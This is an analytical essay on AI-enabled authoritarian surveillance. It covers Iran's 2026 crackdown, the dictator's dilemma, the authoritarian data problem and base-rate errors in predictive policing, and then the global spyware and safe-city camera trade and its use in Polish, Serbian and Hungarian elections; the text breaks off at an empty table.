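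Iran's digital control went well beyond enforcing the dress code. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, by the UN special rapporteur Sato (2026), describes a national network that can keep working when the government cuts the country off from the global internet, and SIM cards that buyers must register. Intelligence agencies reportedly collected lists of social media followers in bulk. In June 2025, authorities in several cities pressed public employees to install state-linked surveillance apps on their phones. Police also arrested organisers before planned gatherings.

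### The January 2026 uprising

On December 28, 2025, economic hardship set off protests that spread to all 31 provinces. On January 8 the authorities cut off nearly all telecommunications, and the killing intensified the same day. Sato received videos and witness accounts of machine guns on vehicles, shots from rooftops into unarmed crowds, and wounds to the head and torso.

The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks. Cutting the network made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for anyone to document the killing, but the state must also have lost much of the online activity it had been monitoring. At the moment of greatest danger, the government evidently thought stopping people from communicating was more important than monitoring them. Small and medium-sized businesses that relied on online platforms reported that the shutdown cut their revenue by up to 80–90%.

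Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) disputes the government's official total and gives a higher minimum based on cases the group had documented. Daily Sabah's *Death toll dispute deepens as Iran says 5,000 died in protests* (2026) reports what an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters. Sato cites the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group that separates confirmed deaths from those it is still checking. The highest figures rely on hospital contacts or unnamed sources. The UK Home Office's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives a range, and Euronews (2026) quotes a surgeon in France who was in touch with Iranian hospitals. Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* repeats a claim by Iran International, a television channel based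 abroad.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, January | 3,117 | Sato |
| Iran Human Rights, January | at least 3,428 | Iran Human Rights |
| Unnamed Iranian official, January | at least 5,000, about 500 of them security forces | Daily Sabah |
| HRANA, February 15 | 7,015 confirmed, another 11,744 under review | Sato |
| Range for mid-January | about 12,000 to 20,000 | UK Home Office |
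| Surgeon citing hospital sources, late January | at least 22,000 | Euronews |
| Iran International, for January 8 and 9 alone | more than 36,500 | Prothom Alo |

HRANA's confirmed count is the best available minimum because it covers deaths the group had verified. It is more than twice the official total, and the true number is probably higher. Sato reports that hospitals recorded gunshot wounds under other diagnoses and that security forces took patients' files, so some deaths may never have reached any list. The figures above 20,000 could be right, but the shutdown made them very hard to check. Even the official total is more than five times the minimum for 2022.

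The identity of the dead is also disputed. The government described 2,427 of them as innocent civilians and security personnel killed by "terrorists", and the remaining 690 as the terrorists. HRANA's confirmed deaths include at least 6,508 protesters, 226 of them minors, and 214 members of the security forces. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

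Security forces relied more on records and phones once they controlled the streets. Officers stopped people and searched their phones for protest material. Security forces also seized lists of admitted patients from hospitals, so some of the wounded stayed at home with infected injuries. HRANA had recorded 42,324 arrests by January 28. The courts were still punishing protesters in November, when the judiciary announced that it had hanged three men. Rad (2026) reports in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* that at least 121 people arrested over the protests had received death sentences.

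The Islamic Republic survived both the uprising and the killing of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Israeli and American airstrikes on February 28. Surveillance may have helped by exposing organisers in earlier years and making people afraid to return to the streets. Nobody can count the protests it prevented, and Iran's system was less complete than China's, so its failure in January doesn't prove that a better one would also have failed. But the government got through January with men who were willing to fire into crowds in every province, not by identifying a few leaders and arresting them quietly. Ceaușescu no longer had such men in December 1989.

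## Why might heavy surveillance leave rulers badly informed?

Iran's government had cameras, phone records and lists of social media followers, and protests still broke out in every province. Its tools may have been too weak, but sceptics of AI surveillance suspect a problem that better tools would not solve. People hide what they think when they know the government is watching, so a government that watches and punishes more may know less about their views. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

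Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* In their model, once repression is heavy enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is. The ruler must either send out the security forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back when the danger may be real. The ruler can escape this dilemma by holding elections that opponents can contest on unequal terms, because the results reveal some of the discontent in a controlled way. A ruler with this information may repress more.

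AI looks like another way out, since it can read everything that people still say and guess at the rest.

### Training a censor on censored speech

Censorship software usually learns from old posts that human reviewers have marked as allowed or forbidden. It learns which words and phrases tend to appear in the forbidden ones. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes this software perform worse, because fearful people stop writing sensitive posts and the software has little to learn from. He calls this the authoritarian data problem.

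Suppose 10,000 people in a city want a minister to resign. If they all say so online, surveillance software can learn thousands of ways of phrasing the demand, but if only the boldest 20 say so, it learns just their favourite slogans. When a scandal later makes everyone angry enough to write, most will use words that the software has never connected with dissent.

Yang tested the argument with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The study's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy dropped more during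 crises, when people revealed more of what they thought. Adding more Chinese posts barely helped, because the new posts had the same gaps as the old ones. Adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which China's censors do not control, improved accuracy significantly.

The experiment used a working commercial model, which makes it better evidence than a simulation built from scratch. But it tested whether software could recognise sensitive posts, which is only part of what a ruler wants to know. It also used only one company's model and was done before large language models were common in censorship.

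In principle, a government could correct its data instead of collecting more. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a statistics paper, proves that distorted text data can be used if the rates of distortion are known. If censors deleted exactly nine in ten complaints about a dam, an analyst could multiply the remaining complaints by ten. China's real rates are hard to estimate, because information officers issue new lists of topics and words every day, and platforms that want to keep their traffic don't fully comply. The central government could recover many of the deleted posts from the platforms, but it has no record of the posts people decided not to write.

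### Foreign data and newer models

Chinese speakers abroad, and those who get around China's internet controls, write a great deal that nobody would dare to post under those controls. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that open societies therefore supply useful material to repressive governments. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, adds that more computing power or better algorithms cannot replace this material.

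Law, the exiled Hong Kong activist, thinks foreign data fill only part of the gap. People inside China write about politics in homophones, puns and allusions that rarely appear on Western platforms, and foreign workers hired to label such posts would miss many of the jokes. He cites simulations in which imported posts did not make up for the bias in domestic ones. Law's view is consistent with Yang's result, since foreign data can help a lot and still leave a gap. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect examples of coded speech there.

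Large language models weaken Yang's argument further. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) noted that such models could learn to pick out a type of text, such as political dissent, from only a few examples. A current model has been trained on much of the world's writing, and an operator can describe in ordinary words what it should look for, so it doesn't need 10,000 domestic examples of calls for a minister to resign. Ryan and colleagues document that Chinese censors have begun to use these models, so Yang's results probably overstate how badly today's software would do in a crisis.

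Censorship can still distort what these models learn. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words used in similar ways close together. The two sets linked ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives. Baidu Baike had more than 27 million entries, by Yang's 2024 count, against 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, so a model trained on both will learn far more from the censored one.

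Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese political communication at Stanford University, encountered a cruder form of censorship when she asked DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall. Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation vanished. She describes this in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (Truex, 2026), an interview with her and Margaret Roberts, the co-author of Yang's work on encyclopedias. Roberts had found that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A police force would not necessarily face all of these problems. Pan notes that the deletion happens in the app, and a ministry running its own copy of the model could leave that filter out.

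Silence is the part of the data problem most likely to last. A good model may detect a complaint however the writer phrases it, but any estimate of the complaints nobody makes is a guess. China's government reduces this problem by allowing a good deal of speech. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), it keeps the internet working as a source of information for the central government while preventing people from using it to organise. Yang does not think repression makes AI useless to dictators. The abstract of his doctoral dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, says that authoritarian politics both enhance and constrain AI.

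### Searching a million people for a hundred opponents

Even with good data, software that predicts who is dangerous will make mistakes. As in face matching, a low threshold produces more false positives, which waste police time and anger harmless people, while a high one produces more false negatives, which leave real opponents free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The Chinese state has taken a role in these settings. Since March 2022, it has required major platforms whose recommendation systems could sway public opinion to register details of those systems with the internet regulator and report changes.

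When opponents are rare, even an accurate surveillance system can flag mostly people who are not opponents. Suppose a million people include 100 real opponents, and a test classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else correctly. It finds 99 of the opponents but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about one flagged person in 102 is an opponent. The police can either ignore the alerts, which makes the system pointless, or investigate more than 10,000 people to find 99 opponents.

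Further tests can remove nearly all false accusations if their errors are unrelated, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are wrong, taken literally, to conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." Suppose the police put everyone flagged through a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. About 98 opponents and 100 harmless people remain. After one more such test, the list contains 97 opponents and one harmless person. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a government must always trade missing opponents against accusing harmless people, but a government that misses three opponents and wrongly accuses one person would hardly notice the trade-off.

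The calculation depends on the tests making unrelated errors. A model that reads messages may flag a novelist who is writing about a coup. Another language model reading the same messages would probably make the same mistake, but bank payments and phone locations would probably clear the novelist. Some harmless people also look like organisers in every kind of record. A union treasurer, for example, collects money from many members, travels to meetings and knows several activists. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 are like the treasurer, so every test flags them.

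| Tests passed | Real opponents still flagged | Harmless people still flagged, if errors are unrelated | Harmless people still flagged, if 1,000 resemble organisers in every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 1,001 |

In the last column, further tests achieve almost nothing, and about ten harmless people remain for every opponent. Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two columns. AI can move them towards the better one by making it easy to compare many different kinds of record. Opponents who hide carefully will have the opposite effect, because they will look harmless in every test.

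A government also has no reliable way to find out how accurate its test for identifying opponents is, because that requires knowing who the real opponents are. If the police detain someone who never goes on to protest, they may have stopped an organiser in time or locked up someone who would have stayed at home, and the record looks the same either way. Convictions are no better as a check if the courts follow the police. Some of the people a ruler should worry about are also not yet opponents. In Kuran's account of revolutions, most participants join only after watching others do so, and a test that assesses each person separately is unlikely to predict that.

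### When a regime can live with mistakes

False positives threaten a ruler only if the people wrongly accused, or their families, turn against the government. Anastasopoulos makes this case in a 2026 interview (Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*). He says a system might correctly find 100 threats but wrongly label 100,000 other people, some of whom would become threats because of the label. He accepts that AI surveillance strengthens rulers in the short run but expects the damage to appear later.

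The damage depends on how many people are wrongly flagged. If one in every 100 of them became an organiser, the single test in the example would create about 100 new organisers while finding 99 existing ones. Two independent tests would create one. Roberts similarly tells Truex that more accurate AI may cause less backlash and so strengthen surveillance.

The penalty also matters, because a person whom the police take from home at night will remember it, as will the neighbours, while a person whose post is quietly hidden from everyone else may never find out. The test in the example would wrongly flag about 14 million of China's 1.4 billion people, only slightly more than the upper end of Pei's estimate for the police watch lists. The Chinese state therefore has experience of handling lists about this long, though doing so takes a great deal of labour. Pan argues that Chinese officials willingly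 accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives, even when the result is mass internment.

Pan also thinks that backlash depends on how many people feel the effects. If most people notice only that street crime has fallen, they have little reason to object. The 2022 lockdowns, by contrast, disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. That disruption included months of confinement as well as health codes that turned red by mistake, so the White Paper protests are weak evidence of how people react to software errors alone.

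People may also get used to being controlled. *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises research by the political scientist Zirui Yang on why citizens of authoritarian states so seldom object to censorship. Yang argues that when censors also remove material with no political content, people come to see censorship as a normal part of life rather than a weapon against critics. If he is right, some kinds of false positive could help a government, at least when the only penalty is a missing post.

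Carrozza and colleagues take the other side, suggesting that constant monitoring erodes trust in the government and that people with less trust are more likely to protest. They also note that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has counted more incidents even as digital control has deepened. But the rising count could reflect unpaid wages and falling house prices more than anger at surveillance, and it might have risen faster without the cameras.

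Police can avoid much of the base-rate problem by searching a smaller group. Suppose 2,000 phones were near a demonstration and 100 belonged to its organisers. The same 99% test would find 99 organisers and wrongly flag only 19 other people. This helps explain why Chinese police were much better at tracing the White Paper protesters than at predicting the protests. Looking for a known face is even easier, because an officer can compare the photograph with the person or check an identity card. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this kind of work well, but they object to using it for prediction across a whole population with no prior suspicion.

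### Fear of a system that makes mistakes

A surveillance system may also keep people quiet without finding anyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. Governments and vendors exaggerate what the software can do, and people censor themselves as a result. They argue that the bluff should collapse once people see the system fail, citing experiments on "algorithm aversion" which found that people who watch an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to rely on it.

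Those experiments are only loosely comparable to policing. The volunteers were deciding whose forecast to trust and could stop using the algorithm, while people who learn that a police system is unreliable still have to live under it. In the example, even the single test flags 99% of opponents and only 1% of everyone else, so keeping quiet is still by far the safer choice. Fear would stop deterring people if punishment became so random that obedience offered no protection, or if so many people disobeyed that the police could not respond, as happened with Iran's dress code.

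Even when fear keeps people obedient, it leaves the ruler badly informed. More people misrepresent their real views, which is known as preference falsification, and surveillance software can't distinguish loyalty from fury in a population that stays silent.

### Officials who report what their superiors want

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn dictatorships' wish to gather all information in one place from a weakness into a strength. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) was written partly in reply. As Farrell later summarised its argument, officials manipulate any number that affects their careers, and machine learning can't solve this problem because it is political.

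A county chief who wants a promotion might report three protests in a year that had ten. A model in the capital trained on such reports would then rate counties with similar wages and land disputes as calm. If nobody sends inspectors as a result, next year's report of three protests will appear to confirm the forecast. Models in democracies can reinforce their own mistakes in this way too, but Farrell and his co-authors expect the problem to be worse in dictatorships, because few people there can openly criticise the results.

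The distortion can also make things look more dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that when leaders demand vigilance, officials have a reason to inflate the number of threats, much as arrest quotas did in Xinjiang. Leaders therefore can't correct the figures by raising them all by the same amount. Companies that sell the software also overstate its reliability. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that Chinese officials play down activity that AI systems have already flagged, and that the altered records then go into the next system.

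Farrell describes the claims in *Spirals of Delusion* as arguments about what is plausible, and says nobody should stake their life on them. Yang's experiment supports the part about frightened citizens, but it didn't test whether officials falsify data. The best evidence that they do is still historical, such as the Stasi's distorted reports.

AI could also let rulers gather information without relying on their officials. A camera can count a crowd whether or not the county chief reports it, and Roberts thinks that automated surveillance might reduce the principal-agent problem. Beijing already uses online complaints to check on local officials. David Yang, who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, argues in *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024) that China's government has largely escaped the dictator's dilemma. In his account, older autocracies relied on coercion and knew little about their people, while China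 uses economic rewards, a sophisticated bureaucracy and technology to rule with plenty of information. He also thinks China might slide back towards the older model as growth slows.

A commenter on Farrell's article raised a different objection, that the Chinese regime has never needed especially good data on public opinion. It has lasted since 1949 on reports from local officials and informants, helped by a cohesive elite and close ties between the Party and the army. Its survival does show that a badly informed regime can last a long time. But its ignorance did great harm during the Great Leap Forward, when local officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain that villages needed to eat, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

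Accurate information also has to reach someone willing to act on it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper, models how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises the stakes of losing power later, so the dictator prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones. Such a ruler might have excellent surveillance software and still start a ruinous war, because even better-informed officials would have no power to object or stop it.

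### Both sides adapt

People change their behaviour once they learn what the police are looking for. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces to confuse recognition software. Others use coded language or leave their phones at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. A model trained on old slang or travel patterns may miss new ones.

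Evasion has drawbacks. In Xinjiang, police treated a phone dropping off the network as a reason to investigate. A code that only close friends understand also does little to bring strangers to a demonstration. People are safest when their evasion looks ordinary. On a visit to China in 2025, Pan saw women everywhere in sun masks that left only their eyes and mouths uncovered. She thinks most wore them to protect their skin, but the masks also hid their faces from cameras.

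The state also adapts to evasion. Speakers at an event held by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation funded mainly by Congress, said that at sensitive moments Chinese authorities cut off virtual private networks, which people use to get past internet controls, and that some of these tools are compromised. Roberts describes the contest as cat and mouse. Each evasion gives the government a reason to collect more data, and people then look for another way around it.

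Language models may help censors work out a new euphemism within hours, but they also make it easier to invent another. Pan doubts that anyone yet knows whether AI will make the censors' job easier, because the models that sort text are also producing far more of it. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download them and remove some of the political restrictions. Roberts suggests that ordinary people could use AI agents to search millions of documents for evidence of corruption, work that once required an organisation.

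## What does the trade in spyware and surveillance systems show?

Few governments could build a system like China's, which draws on domestic software companies, millions of informants and two decades of linked police files. Most buy what they lack from abroad. Some buy commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. Others buy networks of street cameras, with software to analyse the footage. Dictatorships and democracies have bought both, so what happened to them afterwards is further evidence on whether surveillance helps rulers keep power.

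### How spyware gets into a phone

All phone software contains unrepaired mistakes. Spyware makers find some of these mistakes, or buy knowledge of them, and write code that exploits them. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) describes how a product combines several mistakes into a chain to get past the phone's defences one layer at a time. One-click spyware requires the owner to open a link, while zero-click spyware needs nothing from the owner because the first mistake it exploits is in an app that processes incoming messages or calls automatically.

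Once inside a phone, the spyware can read messages after they have been decrypted, so end-to-end encryption no longer protects them. In a July letter, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), wrote that Paragon Solutions' Graphite program takes messages, photos, files and location data, and can switch on the microphone and camera.

Spyware is a tool for targeted surveillance, because the operator has to choose each phone. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli company NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, the best-known spyware, charged $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. At $65,000 each, hacking everyone in a country of 50 million people would cost more than $3 trillion. Wide use would also make Apple or Google more likely to notice and fix the security flaws that the spyware exploits. Poland's previous government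 used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, or about one resident in 66,000, but many more people were exposed because a hacked phone also contains messages that other people sent to its owner.

AI can help with the work before and after the hack. Beforehand, mass surveillance software that sorts a whole population's posts and call records could suggest whose phone is worth spending $65,000 to hack, such as an organiser's. Spyware would then collect the encrypted messages that this software can't read. Afterwards, a small language model priced at $0.10 per million tokens could process 50,000 messages for about ten cents, while an officer who spent five seconds on each would need 69 hours. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools extract data from phones that police have seized, began offering AI summaries of chats in 2025.

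There is little public evidence of how often agencies combine spyware with surveillance systems. Groups such as the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, examine hacked phones, so they learn how the spyware got in but much less about how officers chose the target or analysed the data. AI could also make spyware cheaper by finding software flaws faster, but phone makers can use the same AI to fix them, so it is unclear which side would gain.

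### Makers, investors and buyers

The fullest public map of the industry comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which in 2024 traced links between 435 companies, investors and people in 42 countries. An update, *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), raised the count to 561 in 46 countries. Much of that increase comes from better searching, since only 43 of the 130 new entries date from 2024.

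The change in who pays for the industry is clearer. The number of American investors in the data rose from 11 to 31 in a year, which put the United States ahead of Israel with 26 and Italy with 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. Americans have also bought two of the three best-known makers:

| Maker | Product | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Pegasus | Investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed in 2025 to buy it |
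| Paragon Solutions | Graphite | The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in late 2024, to merge with the security company REDLattice |
| Intellexa | Predator | Its founder, the former Israeli officer Tal Dilian, came under US sanctions in 2024 |

The deal to acquire NSO valued the company at several tens of millions of dollars, though it had once borrowed about $500 million, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*.

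The best data on buyers come from Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023). They found evidence that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. The list is a minimum because most purchases are secret.

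### Why the trade survives sanctions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying them without a licence. It added Intellexa in 2023. The same year President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States or that foreign governments might misuse. In 2024 the Treasury went further against Intellexa, freezing the American assets of Dilian and several associates and forbidding Americans to deal with them.

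These measures made it harder for spyware companies to do business, but they left gaps. The Entity List restricts what Americans may sell to a listed company but does not stop them from buying a share of it. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which by then also traded as Saito Tech. Graham and colleagues think such deals undermine American policy. Lawfare's *Good News* argues instead that American ownership gives the US government more control over an industry that also has lawful customers. That control helps only if the government is willing to use it, and in December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa.

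Middlemen make the trade harder to follow. Brokers buy information about software flaws from researchers and resell it, sometimes through several other brokers. Resellers repackage finished products, often with training and technical support, and many work from countries with weak rules. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers in Mexico, some of which appear to have written misleading contracts to hide that they were selling Pegasus. Panagiotopoulos (2026) notes in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that intermediaries have enabled sales that export controls would otherwise have blocked. Companies also change their names and move between countries. The Italian company Hacking Team, whose leaked files exposed its customers in 2015, now operates as Memento Labs.

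WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO shows how hard it is to control the industry through the courts. Meta-owned WhatsApp sued in 2019 after Pegasus operators used its service to target about 1,400 people. It won, and in 2025 a jury awarded it $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the award to $4 million but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO had told the court that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

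NSO has stayed in business. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold it in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). A Meta engineer testified that 23 new accounts carried signs previously associated with NSO, but Meta would not explain how it recognised them, for fear of helping spyware makers avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Hamilton refused Meta's request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence", according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). NSO's appeal against the original ruling was still in progress in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

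Diplomats have moved more slowly than the courts. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on responsible use of hacking tools, and more than 20 states backed a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. The code covers resellers and brokers, but Roberts and colleagues judge that it gives little attention to what each of them does.

The governments that would have to end the trade are also its customers. The FBI confirmed in 2022 that it had bought a licence for Pegasus, which it said was only for testing. The immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract within weeks, and the Trump administration reactivated it in August 2025. *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), an NPR report published by Wyoming Public Media, found that ICE closed the contract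 on January 20, 2026. But ICE's acting director told members of Congress in April that he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. The Department of Homeland Security would not say which tool, or whether ICE could still use Paragon's products through somebody else. Peters was still asking for the records in July.

NSO wants to return to this market. In November 2025 it appointed David Friedman, Donald Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman, and its executives hope the American takeover will help get it off the Entity List (Kabri, *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*). *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) treats its lobbying as a case study in how spyware companies try to influence democratic governments.

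### Cameras and "safe cities"

Camera systems come closer to mass surveillance than spyware does, because they record everyone who passes. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision sell them abroad as "safe city" packages, which usually combine street cameras, a police control room and software that recognises faces or number plates. Chinese state banks have often lent buyers the money for them.

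Feldstein made the best-known count of these systems, the AI Global Surveillance Index, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). Using news stories, company documents, and official and research reports, he found evidence, mostly from 2017 to 2019, that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries used AI in safe-city systems, face recognition or police software. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries, Huawei alone at least 50, and American companies 32. His 2022 update put the total at 97 of 179.

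The index shows that the technology has spread, but not how much of it each country uses. A trial in one city counts as much as a national network, and lawful uses count as much as abuses. Some of the increase since 2019 may come from better reporting. About half of liberal democracies used AI surveillance in 2019, against 37% of closed autocracies, probably because richer countries buy more technology of every kind. The index therefore gives no reason to treat buying AI surveillance as a sign of dictatorship in itself.

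*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found 201 international deals for Chinese face recognition and 128 for American. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy face recognition from China than from the United States, a difference that did not appear for other advanced technologies. They were especially likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest, much like the Chinese police forces in *AI-tocracy*. The purchases also coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions. The cameras may not have caused these declines, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably both weaken its courts and buy cameras.

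Africa has some of the clearest cases. Researchers for the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, estimated in 2023 that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology. Uganda bought a Huawei camera network for $126 million. In November 2020, after the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine set off deadly protests, police said the cameras had helped them find suspects among the 836 people they had arrested. President Yoweri Museveni won again in 2021, and in January 2026 the electoral commission declared him the winner of a seventh term, after the government shut down the internet. But he has ruled since 1986, and had already been in power for three decades when the cameras arrived.

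The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Zambia's government get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. Huawei denied this. President Edgar Lungu lost the 2021 election by almost a million votes.

Kenya's surveillance network shows that such systems can fall short even against crime. Huawei said that crime fell 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its cameras covered. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, compared this claim with police figures and found a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. In June 2024 young protesters broke into the parliament building in Nairobi, in one of the most heavily watched parts of the country, and the government withdrew the tax bill they opposed. The authorities have since targeted individual critics.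 In 2025 the Citizen Lab found spyware on the phones of two Kenyan filmmakers, installed while the police were holding the devices.

### Watching the opposition before an election

Governments evidently think spyware can help them politically. *Targeting Democracy* (Citizen Lab, 2026) reports that at least 14 people in Serbia, including protesters and opposition politicians, were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on March 29. One of the phones had the first Pegasus infection that the Citizen Lab confirmed anywhere that year, according to *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026). Another victim was Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supported the student protests. The findings about him appeared in October, weeks before parliamentary elections, according to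 *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026).

Poland is the best-documented case of spyware in an election campaign. The Law and Justice government bought Pegasus spyware in 2017. The Citizen Lab later found that the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's national campaign, had been hacked 33 times in 2019. State television broadcast altered versions of his messages, and Law and Justice kept its majority in the lower house that October. A commission of the Senate, which the opposition controlled, concluded in 2023 that the election had not been fair, though nobody can say how many votes the hacking changed.

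Law and Justice lost power after the October 2023 election, when three opposition groups together won a majority. By then it had almost stopped using Pegasus. Prosecutors counted 162 targets in 2021 and nine in 2022, and Polish media reported that NSO had withdrawn the country's licence. The defeat is therefore poor evidence about what Pegasus could have done for the party, but the case does suggest that a ruler who rents surveillance from a foreign company can lose access to it. Paragon similarly said it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies after they declined its help to find out whether someone had used Graphite against a journalist.

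A foreign supplier may also see what its customer collects. On December 2, 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that NSO "had full access" to the material Poland's previous government had gathered (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has previously said that only its customers run Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what customers collect. Amnesty International said NSO's own documents show that the company monitors its customers' systems, which is less than the full access Tusk alleged. Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa, another spyware maker, could get into its customers' systems remotely. The day before Tusk's statement, Polish prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. According to the justice minister, the targets included Radosław Sikorski, now deputy prime minister, and two members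 of Tusk's family.

### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary is a harder test of the idea that surveillance entrenches a government, because Viktor Orbán had many other advantages. Over sixteen years in power, his party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution and the election law and brought much of the media under friendly owners. In 2021 an international group of news organisations found more than 300 Hungarian phone numbers on a leaked list of possible targets of the Pegasus spyware, and a senior Fidesz politician later admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. Hungary's data protection authority declared its use lawful. Orbán won the next election, in April 2022, with 54% of the vote.

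Orbán lost the next election, on April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a handout by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, reports that Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, against 36.7% and 52 seats for Fidesz. Turnout was 79%. Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026) and de Kergolay's *Hungary After Orbán* (2026) also describe the end of Orbán's rule.

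D-Hub credits the result mainly to organising on the ground. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and Tisza had over 2,500 local groups that worked with some independence. D-Hub is a campaign network, so it has a reason to stress organising over other causes, such as the state of the economy. If its account is right, though, it suggests a limit to what spyware can do. Hacking a few hundred phones can expose a campaign's leaders and plans, but it cannot stop thousands of local groups from meeting openly, and the vote count does not depend on the campaign keeping its plans secret.

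### What the comparison can prove

Several other governments bought Pegasus and lost office, while others have kept it.

| Government | Evidence that it bought or used Pegasus | What happened |
|---|---|---|
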